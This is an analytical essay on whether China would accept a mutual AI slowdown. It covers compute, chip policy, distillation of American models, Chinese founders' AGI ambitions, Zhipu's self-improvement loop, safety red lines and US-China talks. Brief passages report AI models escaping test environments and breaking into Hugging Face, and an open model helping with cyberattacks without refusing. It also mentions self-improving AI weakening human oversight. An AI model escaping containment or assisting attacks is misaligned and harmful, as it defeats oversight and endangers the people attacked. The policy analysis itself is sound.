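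Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. According to Epoch's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the site has the computing power of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, draws 170 megawatts for its computers and cost $6.4 billion. Huawei has more than quadrupled the site's capacity since June 2025, and Epoch expects it to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028. That would still be only about an eighth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

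Epoch used satellite pictures to work out when each building at Horinger opened, looking for moving fans in the cooling towers and cars parked outside. This supports Chan's view that China couldn't hide an enormous AGI project. He told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026) that the United States would notice the amount of power, construction and hardware such a project would need.

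China cannot easily close the gap with chips of its own. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to supply data fast enough, and China makes little of it. Epoch estimates that in 2028 Nvidia will have eleven times as much usable memory as Huawei and get nine times as much compute out of each gigabyte. Together, these differences would make Nvidia's output 99 times Huawei's, which gives the 1 per cent figure. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory that year, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

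Spending is just as lopsided. Stanford's 2026 index put private investment in American AI at $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). Graylin says American technology companies have committed more than $800 billion a year in capital spending on AI for 2025 to 2027. Chan notes in Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that Alibaba, one of China's biggest investors in AI, plans to spend over $53 billion in three years, which is about $18 billion a year. China's six leading AI companies also earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, by Epoch's estimate, so they have less of their own money to spend.

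State money doesn't make up the difference, although it is hard to total because ministries, provinces and state banks all contribute. The largest single sum is probably the third national chip fund, which Beijing set up in 2024 with 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. The fund invests over many years and in chips of every kind. If it spent everything on AI in a single year, that would equal only about 6 per cent of what American companies spend.

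*Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, contrasts American spending on frontier models with China's emphasis on open models and rapid deployment. Spending totals alone can't show whether China prefers this approach or lacks the chips to follow the American one. Beijing's response when Washington offered it more chips would be a better test.

### The chips Beijing turned down

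In April 2025 Washington stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip that the company had weakened to comply with earlier controls. Washington reversed the decision in July. On 31 July the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. In September the *Financial Times* reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market.

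In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a much better chip than the H20 though not its best. Beijing required Chinese companies to get approval before buying any. Graylin wrote in 2026 that remarks by the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested Nvidia had sold no H200s to China. Egypt Independent reported that Beijing had not officially approved imports. The approval requirement therefore worked much like a ban for at least several months.

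Nvidia said it sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Washington had blocked the chip for most of that quarter, so the lack of sales mainly reflects American policy and isn't further evidence of a Chinese boycott.

Beijing gave up a lot of computing power by refusing the H200. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that if the United States exported three million H200s in 2026, China would have more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Chinese companies badly wanted the chips. Paul Triolo told Egypt Independent that these companies could not get enough chips from domestic suppliers, and that Beijing was in a bind.

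Chan concludes that China's leaders see AI as a medium- to long-term bet. If they were sprinting towards AGI, he told Douthat, they would have "gobbled up" the chips as quickly as possible, because Washington might stop selling them at any time. They held back because they wanted to avoid depending on the United States and to keep customers for their own chip industry.

An independent chip supply would also be useful to a government that wanted superintelligence eventually. If Huawei's customers all switched to Nvidia, Huawei would have less money and experience with which to improve, and Washington could then cut China off again. A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years, and expected it to settle the contest with America, should have taken Nvidia's chips and worried about Huawei later. One that expected it in fifteen years might have refused them, as Beijing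 did. The refusal is therefore good evidence that Beijing isn't racing urgently for superintelligence, but only weak evidence that it doesn't want it at all.

Chan also guesses that Beijing would not pursue AGI even if it had all the American chips it could use. He thinks it would deploy better models and run its current programme on a larger scale. That is plausible, but the H200 episode can't confirm it, because Beijing never had the chips.

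The refusal also hurt China less than it seemed to, because Chinese companies had other ways to use American hardware. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total compute and eight times what Horinger has now. The estimate is rough, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Customs records also show signs of the trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

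Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries and use them over the internet. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that provided Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. American investigators suspect Megaspeed of also diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China.

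Washington has now moved to stop the renting. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires data centres abroad to have a licence to use advanced American chips if they provide "significant" computing to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Sellers also need licences to send such chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned customers.

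This makes Beijing's next decision about the H200 more informative than its last one. If Beijing still keeps the chips out after its companies have lost access to rented ones, it must value independence very highly. If it starts to approve purchases, its earlier refusal depended partly on its companies having other sources.

Either way, Beijing has already accepted slower progress at the frontier to get something it wanted more, and it did so unilaterally and against its companies' wishes. This doesn't show that it would do the same for safety, but it is evidence against the common claim that no Chinese government would ever hold its laboratories back.

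### Open models, export licences and the army

Beijing has shown no such reluctance to let powerful models leave the country. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change it and remove its safeguards, and the company that released it cannot take it back.

In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and planned to publish its weights within days. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers found it well below the best American models at hacking. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was the best open-weight model so far at these tasks and that it helped with attacks without refusing. A government that was very worried about AI-enabled hacking would have had a reason to stop or delay the release.

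Beijing could have intervened in the release of open models. Graylin regards open release as a commercial choice: Alibaba wanted customers for its cloud business, DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers, and ByteDance keeps its Doubao chatbot closed. But he adds that the state can direct companies when it thinks important interests are at stake, and that it has pushed some leading laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips before releasing them. So officials were willing to interfere with releases to help Huawei, but there is much less sign that they did so to prevent hacking.

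Open release also makes a mutual slowdown harder. The two governments could agree to stop training stronger models, but they could not recall the ones already published. Thousands of people could keep improving those, though without the computing power needed to train a new frontier model. On the other hand, China could keep much of its foreign business in open models during a pause, because those models bring in users without much further training. China Daily reported that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model over 30 days to early October on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models.

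In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The news report *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* explains that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on computers overseas, but not to offer it to foreigners through a website or app. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing procedure. ChinaTalk reported that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the ministry issues its final list.

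The ministry listed preventing misuse among its aims, and a licensing office could in principle block the export of a dangerous model. But the draft governs who may have Chinese technology, and a company could still build a system as powerful as it liked and use it in China. The controls are much more like American export controls than a slowdown. They suggest that Beijing now thinks China has AI technology worth protecting, a belief that would have seemed implausible in 2023.

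China's armed forces show no restraint either. Chan writes for Brookings that military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence. The Five-Year Plan promotes "intelligentised" warfare, which means using AI throughout the People's Liberation Army, for example to find targets, help commanders decide and guide groups of drones. Because the government has written this into its plans, it is unlikely to accept a general halt to military AI.

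A limit on frontier training might matter less to the army. A drone needs a small, fast model that can recognise a vehicle while running on the drone's own chip, and the army can keep improving such models even if the largest ones stop advancing. Hacking is the main exception, because stronger general models are also better at it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude models to automate much of a hacking campaign. By September 2026 criminals and lone individuals were hacking in the same way, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

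That case suggests an American slowdown would both help and hurt China's security services. They would face weaker American hacking tools, but they would also have weaker American tools to misuse. American defenders would lose some of their lead in hacking models. Chan thinks even a few months' lead is valuable because it lets American organisations find and repair their own weaknesses before a Chinese model can exploit them.

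### Influence on the American debate

A covert Chinese campaign for American AI rules, or against American data centres, would reveal that Beijing wants American AI to slow down, which it has good reason not to say openly. But American opposition to data centres is poor evidence of such a campaign, because Americans have many reasons of their own to dislike them. Anyone who blamed Beijing for that opposition would have to trace accounts or money to a Chinese state body, and then show that the messages reached people and changed what they did.

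The rare earths industry provides a precedent. In 2022 the American security company Mandiant described a network of fake accounts that promoted Chinese interests. Some posed as Texans worried about pollution from a planned rare earths plant. China dominates the processing of these metals, so it had an interest in delaying a competitor. Mandiant found that few real people had responded.

A similar campaign against data centres would suggest that someone in the Chinese system wanted American AI construction to slow down. The leadership might not have made any decision about frontier models, since propaganda networks also exploit quarrels simply because they divide Americans. If the campaign reached as few people as the one in Texas, it would be some evidence of what Beijing wants, but it would not explain why Americans oppose data centres.

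### How much China depends on American models

Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, learn from American research, and use American chips. An American slowdown would directly reduce only what they could copy from new models and research. Their supply of American chips depends on export controls, which Washington could tighten or loosen with or without a slowdown.

Distillation has received the most attention. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English to further train an Alibaba model. They could reuse the examples without paying for more answers from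 an American model. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

Companies now do this on a much larger scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its September figures, reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), were higher. The figures cover periods of different lengths, so the table adds a daily average.

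| Company | Exchanges Anthropic attributed to it | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

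On 8 September three American security agencies called distillation the "critical core" of how Chinese companies develop models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The agencies also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The Chinese documents that Reuters reviewed encourage distillation in general as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but they do not tell companies to distil American models.

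China's commerce ministry called the accusations "groundless and legally unsound". Chinese regulators had told American officials in July that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting if it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no firm commitment. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) also calls it a widely accepted industry technique. That is correct, and American laboratories distil their own models all the time, but the dispute is about distilling someone else's model through fake accounts and against the owner's terms.

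None of these numbers measures how much the Chinese models improved as a result. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason for the narrowing gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chan thinks distillation helps an already good laboratory, especially with a weakness such as programming, but would not be enough for a beginner to reach the frontier.

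According to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026), ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, forbade researchers to distil rivals' models that year and accepted slower progress as a result. Anthropic has not accused the company of distillation. Yet Zhang Yaqin lists its Doubao models among the Chinese ones that have reached the global top tier. If both accounts are right, a Chinese laboratory can get close to the frontier without distillation, though more slowly. ByteDance is very rich, however, so a start-up that gave up distillation might do worse.

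Kimi K3 was far behind at hacking, and The Decoder suggests that Moonshot's reliance on distillation may explain why. A model trained on another model's outputs can copy only what those outputs contain, and American companies try to stop their models from helping with attacks. If this explanation is right, Chinese models would be closest to American ones on ordinary work and furthest behind on the dangerous abilities that worry governments most.

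Learning from research is harder to measure, and some American companies now learn from Chinese work too. Chinese laboratories usually publish detailed papers with their models, while the leading American ones keep their methods secret. Graylin points out that the American company Cursor advertised a programming model as its own when it had built it on top of one of Moonshot's. But Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, told China Daily that China still needed more breakthroughs of its own instead of improvements to existing approaches.

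The evidence suggests that Chinese progress depends significantly, but far from completely, on the American frontier. If American developers slowed down alone, China would gain ground, but by less than one month for each month of American delay. The evidence does not support a more exact estimate.

Events since the summer may soon show more clearly how much Chinese developers depend on American models. Anthropic said in an October update that its new safeguards left distillers with 90 to 99 per cent less data, EconoTimes reports. OpenAI took similar measures, and many Chinese companies turned to Google's models instead, according to The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. If Google also blocks distillation, Chinese developers will have to work much as they would if they were getting nothing new from American frontier models.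 If they still keep pace, their dependence was small and they would gain a great deal from an American slowdown. They would gain less if they fell behind.

Washington also restricted rented chips in the same months. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes companies under pressure from both measures, so a wider gap in 2027 would not by itself show which one caused it. Comparing ByteDance with its rivals could help to separate the two effects. If ByteDance has kept to its ban, the loss of distillation should hardly affect it, while the chip rule could hurt it as much as anyone. If Alibaba and Moonshot fell behind ByteDance over the next year, that would suggest they had depended heavily on American models.

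## What Chinese researchers, companies and the public think

Chinese AI companies would gain from an American slowdown and lose from a Chinese one, and they can tell officials so. Scientists also advise the government, and the Party watches public opinion closely even though voters can't remove it from power. None of these groups speaks for Beijing, but their views show what advice and pressure it receives.

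### What Liang Wenfeng told investors

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, rarely speaks in public. In July 2026, a transcript of his May meeting with potential investors spread across Chinese social media. Feng (2026) reported in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* that DeepSeek had not confirmed it was genuine. According to 姚 (2026), in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*, speech-recognition software produced the text, AI tidied it up without marking the speakers, and no recording was public. But an institution that invested in DeepSeek vouched for the contents to 李 and 温 (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, so the gist is probably reliable, though individual words and numbers may be wrong.

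Liang said DeepSeek worked only on the "main line" of AGI and treated its chatbot and business services as by-products. He described progress as a staircase. Last year's step was chain-of-thought, in which a model reasons at length before it answers, and this year's is agents. The next is continual learning, which would let a model keep acquiring knowledge while in use. He thought such a model could do everything people do, including developing its own successor. He expected robots that do housework to come after that. In another collection of his remarks, *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), Liang says that DeepSeek builds its models primarily for its own researchers, because that is the fastest way to AGI.

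He blamed China's lag entirely on computing power. By his estimate, the largest models in the world use about 800 billion parameters at a time, and the largest Chinese ones use only tens of billions. Training a model as big as the world's largest would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, not counting those needed for research. If he is right, an American slowdown would help DeepSeek mainly by giving it time to get more chips, and would help much less if it got none.

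Liang also said that if the technology stopped advancing, DeepSeek could put all its effort into selling access to its models, and that would be enough. So he doesn't seem to think a mutual pause would ruin his company, though it would stop the only work he says he cares about.

ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* points out that the dangers of AGI never came up in Liang's nearly four-hour meeting with investors. That would be an unusual place to discuss human extinction, so the omission doesn't prove that he is indifferent to it. But he gave no sign of wanting anyone to slow down.

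### AI that improves AI

Zhipu, also called Z.ai, has said more than DeepSeek about how it hopes to reach recursive self-improvement. In a July 2026 letter to staff, its co-founder Tang Jie promised two years of investment in frontier research and said the company would not pursue quick money from AI applications (Jiang, 2026, *China’s Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI*). 36氪's *智谱创始人唐杰发内部信：“GLM时刻”之后，什么是更重要的事* (2026) lists the three things Zhipu is now focusing on as long tasks, fully autonomous agents and self-evolving models.

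In September Tang announced a first result. 第一财经 reported that an agent running on Zhipu's GLM-5.3 model had done most of the work of adapting a sister model to Chinese chips, and that the system's throughput had risen 3.2 times in two weeks. 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) explains how. The agent wrote code well enough but often could not tell why a change had made things worse. A test showing that throughput had dropped by 20 per cent took hours and did not locate the fault. So Zhipu's engineers gave the agent small, quick checks that showed whether a calculation was right, where the time was going, and which option worked best under which conditions. In one case the agent traced a delay through two programming languages and found a lock that stopped data transfers from overlapping with other work. Removing the lock cut the overhead of those transfers from over 30 per cent to less than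 1 per cent.

Tang said that Zhipu was "still far from" recursive self-improvement but that "the smallest loop already exists". People still set the goals and review every risky change. Running a model faster doesn't make it more intelligent, but it frees chips for research, which matters a lot to a company short of them.

Zhipu had raised 33.5 billion yuan the week before and earmarked 60 per cent of it, about 20 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), for self-improvement, 凤凰网 reports. The company wants each generation of models to produce training data, practice tasks and better software for the next. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that in November Tang called self-improvement a critical path to AGI but warned that it created new risks for human oversight. Zhipu's main project could one day fall under the narrow restrictions that Gao Wen proposed in Hong Kong.

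Other companies say less. Moonshot describes its goals as AGI and globalisation, Martin Chorzempa told Thompson. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, wants to build a long-term organisation for AGI in China and thinks the country does too little exploratory research. In 华尔街见闻's *汤道生 x 姚顺雨：腾讯AI下半场*, he compares the present to the 1970s, when personal computers had just appeared, which suggests he doesn't expect the race to end in two years. His team's stated plans are more conventional than Zhipu's. According to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models*, the team is spending heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and wants its next model to be much bigger.

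### Are Chinese companies chasing AGI?

Most analysts disagree with Chorzempa's view that many Chinese companies are serious about AGI. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, says in Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* that the Chinese AI community is more interested in practical applications than in AGI timelines or an intelligence explosion. Zilan Qian reports in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that many AI governance researchers in China think only DeepSeek, and perhaps now Zhipu, is really pursuing AGI.

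The events of 2026 support Chorzempa's view, at least on what companies say they want. But founders have reasons to exaggerate. Yan Junjie of MiniMax promised in July, after the company's shares had fallen a long way, to take no salary until it reached AGI. The shares fell another 17 per cent the following Monday. The 20 billion yuan that Zhipu has earmarked is stronger evidence than a promise about a salary, although Zhipu could still change its plans for the money.

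Qian gives a reason outsiders may have missed the trend. American executives usually expect AGI to come from software that writes better software, but many leading Chinese scientists think a machine must learn from the physical world. As she reconstructs this path, a model first learns to handle images and sound as well as language, then learns to predict how the world will respond to its actions, and finally learns by acting in a robot body. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who began working on such robots in the 1980s, thinks real intelligence can't be separated from a body. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, argues that AI must get beyond existing data to surpass people, because that data contains only what people have already expressed.

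This theory suits China, which has many robot factories and few advanced chips, just as Americans with plenty of chips have a theory that suits them. Qian thinks the chip shortage, the government's wish for AI applications and sincere belief in the theory probably shaped one another.

Chinese companies may also be doing what Americans would call recursive self-improvement under other names. MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported a system that had discovered more than 100 new model designs in two days, and it presented the work as a contribution to AI Plus. Qian does not think they are hiding anything, since automating programming is useful whatever one believes about AGI.

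Liang doesn't fit her picture well, because he puts robots last, after AI has begun to improve itself, and dismisses models of the physical world as a side issue. Zhipu's loop also runs entirely in software. The two companies that talk most about AGI are therefore closer to the American view than the scientists Qian quotes are. This difference would matter a good deal for an agreed slowdown, because a treaty that limited AI systems writing their own successors would directly restrict Zhipu and DeepSeek but could leave a programme to build robots that learn almost unaffected.

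Investors did not obviously regard an American slowdown as good for China. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, 第一财经 reported that shares in Hong Kong's two big AI model companies had fallen sharply, and blamed new fundraising and signs of a slowdown among foreign giants. This is weak evidence, because share issues often depress prices. But if traders had expected Chinese companies to profit greatly while the Americans waited, signs of a slowdown should have pushed the shares up.

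### Scientists who want limits

Some of China's most distinguished computer scientists have asked for much stricter limits on AI than any company or ministry has. Their main forum is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that began in Britain in October 2023. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" that no AI should cross. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The others concerned seeking power, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks, and deceiving developers. In Shanghai in July 2025, the group asked governments to agree on red lines that they could verify.

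Zhipu's current loop stays within the scientists' proposed limit on self-improvement, because its engineers approve the risky changes. As Tang gets closer to a system that doesn't need those engineers, he also approaches what the scientists wanted to forbid.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the American organisation behind the 2023 pause letter, published a shorter and more radical statement. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, and Zhang Yaqin, the Tsinghua dean who thinks China is only months behind, both signed. Both have also described how AGI might be built. The two positions are consistent if they think human-level AI is manageable but AI far beyond that level is not, or if they just want safety to be established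 first.

Signing these documents doesn't commit a scientist to stop his own research, and none of the signatories could make promises for the Chinese government. But the documents do show that Americans are not the only ones who fear losing control of AI. Lily Kuo's report is probably right that such doomsday warnings feel remote and Western to many in China, but the country's best-known computer scientist is an exception.

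### Thresholds and pledges

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has tried to make red lines measurable for developers. It published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework sets two thresholds for each danger, a yellow line and a red line. Below the yellow line, a developer may release a model normally and keep monitoring it. Between the two lines, it should strengthen its safeguards and control who uses the model. Above the red line, it should suspend development, release or both.

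The laboratory then tested leading Chinese and foreign models and found none above a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuading and manipulating people, and the laboratory could not rule out that models were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. None crossed even the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. These results are well out of date, since they came a year before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

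The red zone amounts to a slowdown, though it isn't called one. Unlike China's binding rules on chatbots, it applies to development as well as release. But the framework is voluntary, and its authors set the boundaries between zones. A laboratory that wanted to continue could argue that its model was still in the yellow zone.

Companies have promised less. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance of China, a state-backed body. They agreed to test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data and equipment, be more open with the public, and study frontier risks, but they did not name a test result that would make them stop.

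Zhipu had made a stronger promise seven months earlier, as the only Chinese company among the first signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul. The signatories agreed to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also agreed to publish their plans by the next summit, in February 2025, but Zhipu missed that deadline. Each company chooses its own thresholds, and no one can punish it for ignoring them. To keep its promise, Zhipu would need to set a limit on self-improvement before spending its 20 billion yuan.

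### What surveys show

Chinese people who answer surveys are far more positive about AI than Americans.

| Survey | Sample and date | Question | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos *AI Monitor* | 23,685 adults in 32 countries, April and May 2024 | AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks | 83% | 39% |
| Edelman flash poll | Five countries, autumn 2025 | Trust AI | 87% | 32% |
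| Edelman flash poll | The same | Embrace the growing use of AI | 54% | 17% |

Edelman found that almost nine in ten Chinese respondents trusted AI but only a little over half welcomed more of it, so it would be a mistake to read too much into either result alone.

Ipsos cautions that its online sample in China is more urban, educated and affluent than the population. The survey therefore underrepresents poorer rural people, such as farmers in Gansu, who may have less to gain from AI.

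Some respondents may also give the answer they think is safe. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick measured this for a more sensitive subject in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). When they asked people directly, more than 90 per cent said they supported the Party. They then gave people lists of statements, only some of which included one about the Party, and asked how many they agreed with, so nobody had to reveal which ones. By comparing the answers to the two kinds of list, they estimated support at between 50 and 70 per cent. If the answers about AI were inflated by the same 20 to 40 points, Ipsos's 83 per cent would become 43 to 63 per cent, still above the American figure. The real distortion is probably smaller, since a question about AI products is much less dangerous than one about the Party.

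A bigger problem is that these surveys are about products. Someone can love a translation app and still want laboratories not to build superintelligence. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey, 64 per cent of American respondents said developers should never build superhuman AI, or should not build it until it was proven safe. Pollsters have seldom asked people in China such questions.

In April 2023 the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, a Beijing organisation led by Zeng Yi, asked 566 people in China about the pause letter. About 27 per cent supported a six-month pause on systems stronger than GPT-4, while more than 90 per cent wanted a framework of ethics, safety and governance for every large model used in public services. People who answer a safety organisation's survey are likely to worry more than average, so support for a pause among the whole population may have been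 lower. That summer the government introduced rules rather than a pause. The survey took place before most Chinese people had used a chatbot, and three years before any model escaped from a test environment.

### Who can move the leadership

Scientists have the best access to China's leaders. Zheng Nanning, who lectured to the Politburo in April 2025, thinks of AGI as a machine that can perceive, act in and adapt to the physical and social world. Qian also finds that the 15th Five-Year Plan repeats ideas that Chinese researchers had linked to AGI a year or two earlier, such as groups of agents with a collective intelligence. The planners could have picked up those terms from the industry generally, so the overlap only suggests that researchers influenced the plan. Policy also affects how researchers present their work, and Qian describes some who justify work on AGI as a contribution to AI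 Plus.

Scientists could use the same access to warn officials. A scientist who has signed a call for red lines can repeat it on an advisory committee, and November's *Qiushi* article used language about human survival that such scientists had been using for years. But officials can also listen to Gao, who puts development first, or to company researchers. In March 2026 Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's work on AI models, told a Beijing forum of policymakers and investors that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI’s holy grail*).

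Companies can influence the details of policy. They helped to soften the chatbot rules in 2023, when the growth ministries wanted the same thing, but could not persuade Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's H200 chips freely. They may not know what policies Beijing is planning. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, heads of laboratories at a Shanghai conference in July 2026 said the government had put no pressure on them to stop releasing open models, although the press was already reporting that Beijing might restrict exports of advanced ones. The commerce ministry's draft export controls followed three months later.

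Nicholas Bequelin of Yale Law School explains this weakness in The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns*. Officials are "within the system", while entrepreneurs are outside it and depend on officials for licences, credit and access. In 2020 the authorities stopped Ant Group, a finance company founded by Jack Ma, from selling shares, and Ma largely disappeared from public view for five years. A founder who remembers that will lobby quietly and is unlikely to defy an order to slow down. Liang and Tang's enthusiasm for AGI would therefore make such an order less likely but not impossible.

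The public has influence mainly when the Party fears unrest. In Bequelin's account, the state looks for grievances early and then decides whether to accommodate or suppress them. Job losses are one such grievance, and the taxi drivers' protests in Wuhan and the State Council's October 2026 opinions on AI and employment suggest that officials are paying attention. Fear of superintelligence has not become one so far. The Chinese authorities allow many kinds of complaint, but Bequelin finds that they consistently stop people from organising independently. A Chinese scientist who wants a pause can therefore only try to persuade officials, while someone in California who wants one can march, sue, or pay for a candidate's advertisements.

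## What Beijing has agreed to in talks with Washington

In talks with Washington, Beijing has agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that the two governments should discuss AI and warn each other when something goes badly wrong. None of this slows AI development. The Trump administration isn't known to have asked for a slowdown, so Beijing has never had to accept or refuse one in negotiations.

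### Human control of nuclear weapons

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, while Joe Biden was president. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions and wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments' accounts of the meeting include this statement. The United States, Britain and France had made the same promise in 2022. Two months before the Lima meeting, about 60 countries at a conference in Seoul supported a document with a similar line, but Beijing declined to endorse it.

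Beijing gave up very little by making the promise, since Xi has no reason to let a machine start a nuclear war without his approval. Neither government defined human control, so an AI could still sort radar warnings and recommend a response to a leader who has ten minutes to decide. The two governments also did not agree on any way to check each other's compliance.

### Beijing, May 2026

When Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start talks on AI between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). They signed nothing on AI, and four months later the American chips that Washington had licensed for sale to China still weren't being shipped, as Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

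The leaders also set up a Board of Trade. CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* calls such boards "a management device" and says this one seems to cover only "non-sensitive goods". That would leave out AI, advanced chips and export controls, so Beijing could not use the board to offer soybean purchases in return for processors.

The summit's main slogan was a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) describes this relationship as based on "fairness and reciprocity". By September the Chinese version listed respect, fairness and reciprocity.

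Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, thinks Beijing came to talks on AI because America was ahead. Chinese state media and commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) thought Washington had asked for the talks because it feared that China, which had just signed AI partnerships with 28 countries, was gaining the upper hand. If each side believes its own explanation, it will expect better terms by waiting.

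Beijing may also want to talk for reasons unrelated to restraint. Former American officials interviewed for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) said that safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can presumably learn the same about the United States.

### Washington, September 2026

The AI talks took place alongside trade negotiations. On 20 September Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the American trade representative in New York, mainly to discuss trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) adds in one sentence that they also discussed AI. Combining the two makes it easier to bargain over chips, but it puts economic officials in charge of a subject that others in Beijing know better.

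Xi arrived three days later. At the White House he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump had written that superintelligence would be a big topic but he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", as Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026) reported. Trump has said this was China's position too.

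Trump evidently meant adding no new restrictions when he spoke of leaving AI exactly where it is, although the phrase literally describes a pause. The published Chinese accounts neither confirm nor deny what he said about China. His remark could be compatible with Xi's request for safeguards if Xi wanted AI kept under control without anyone slowing its development.

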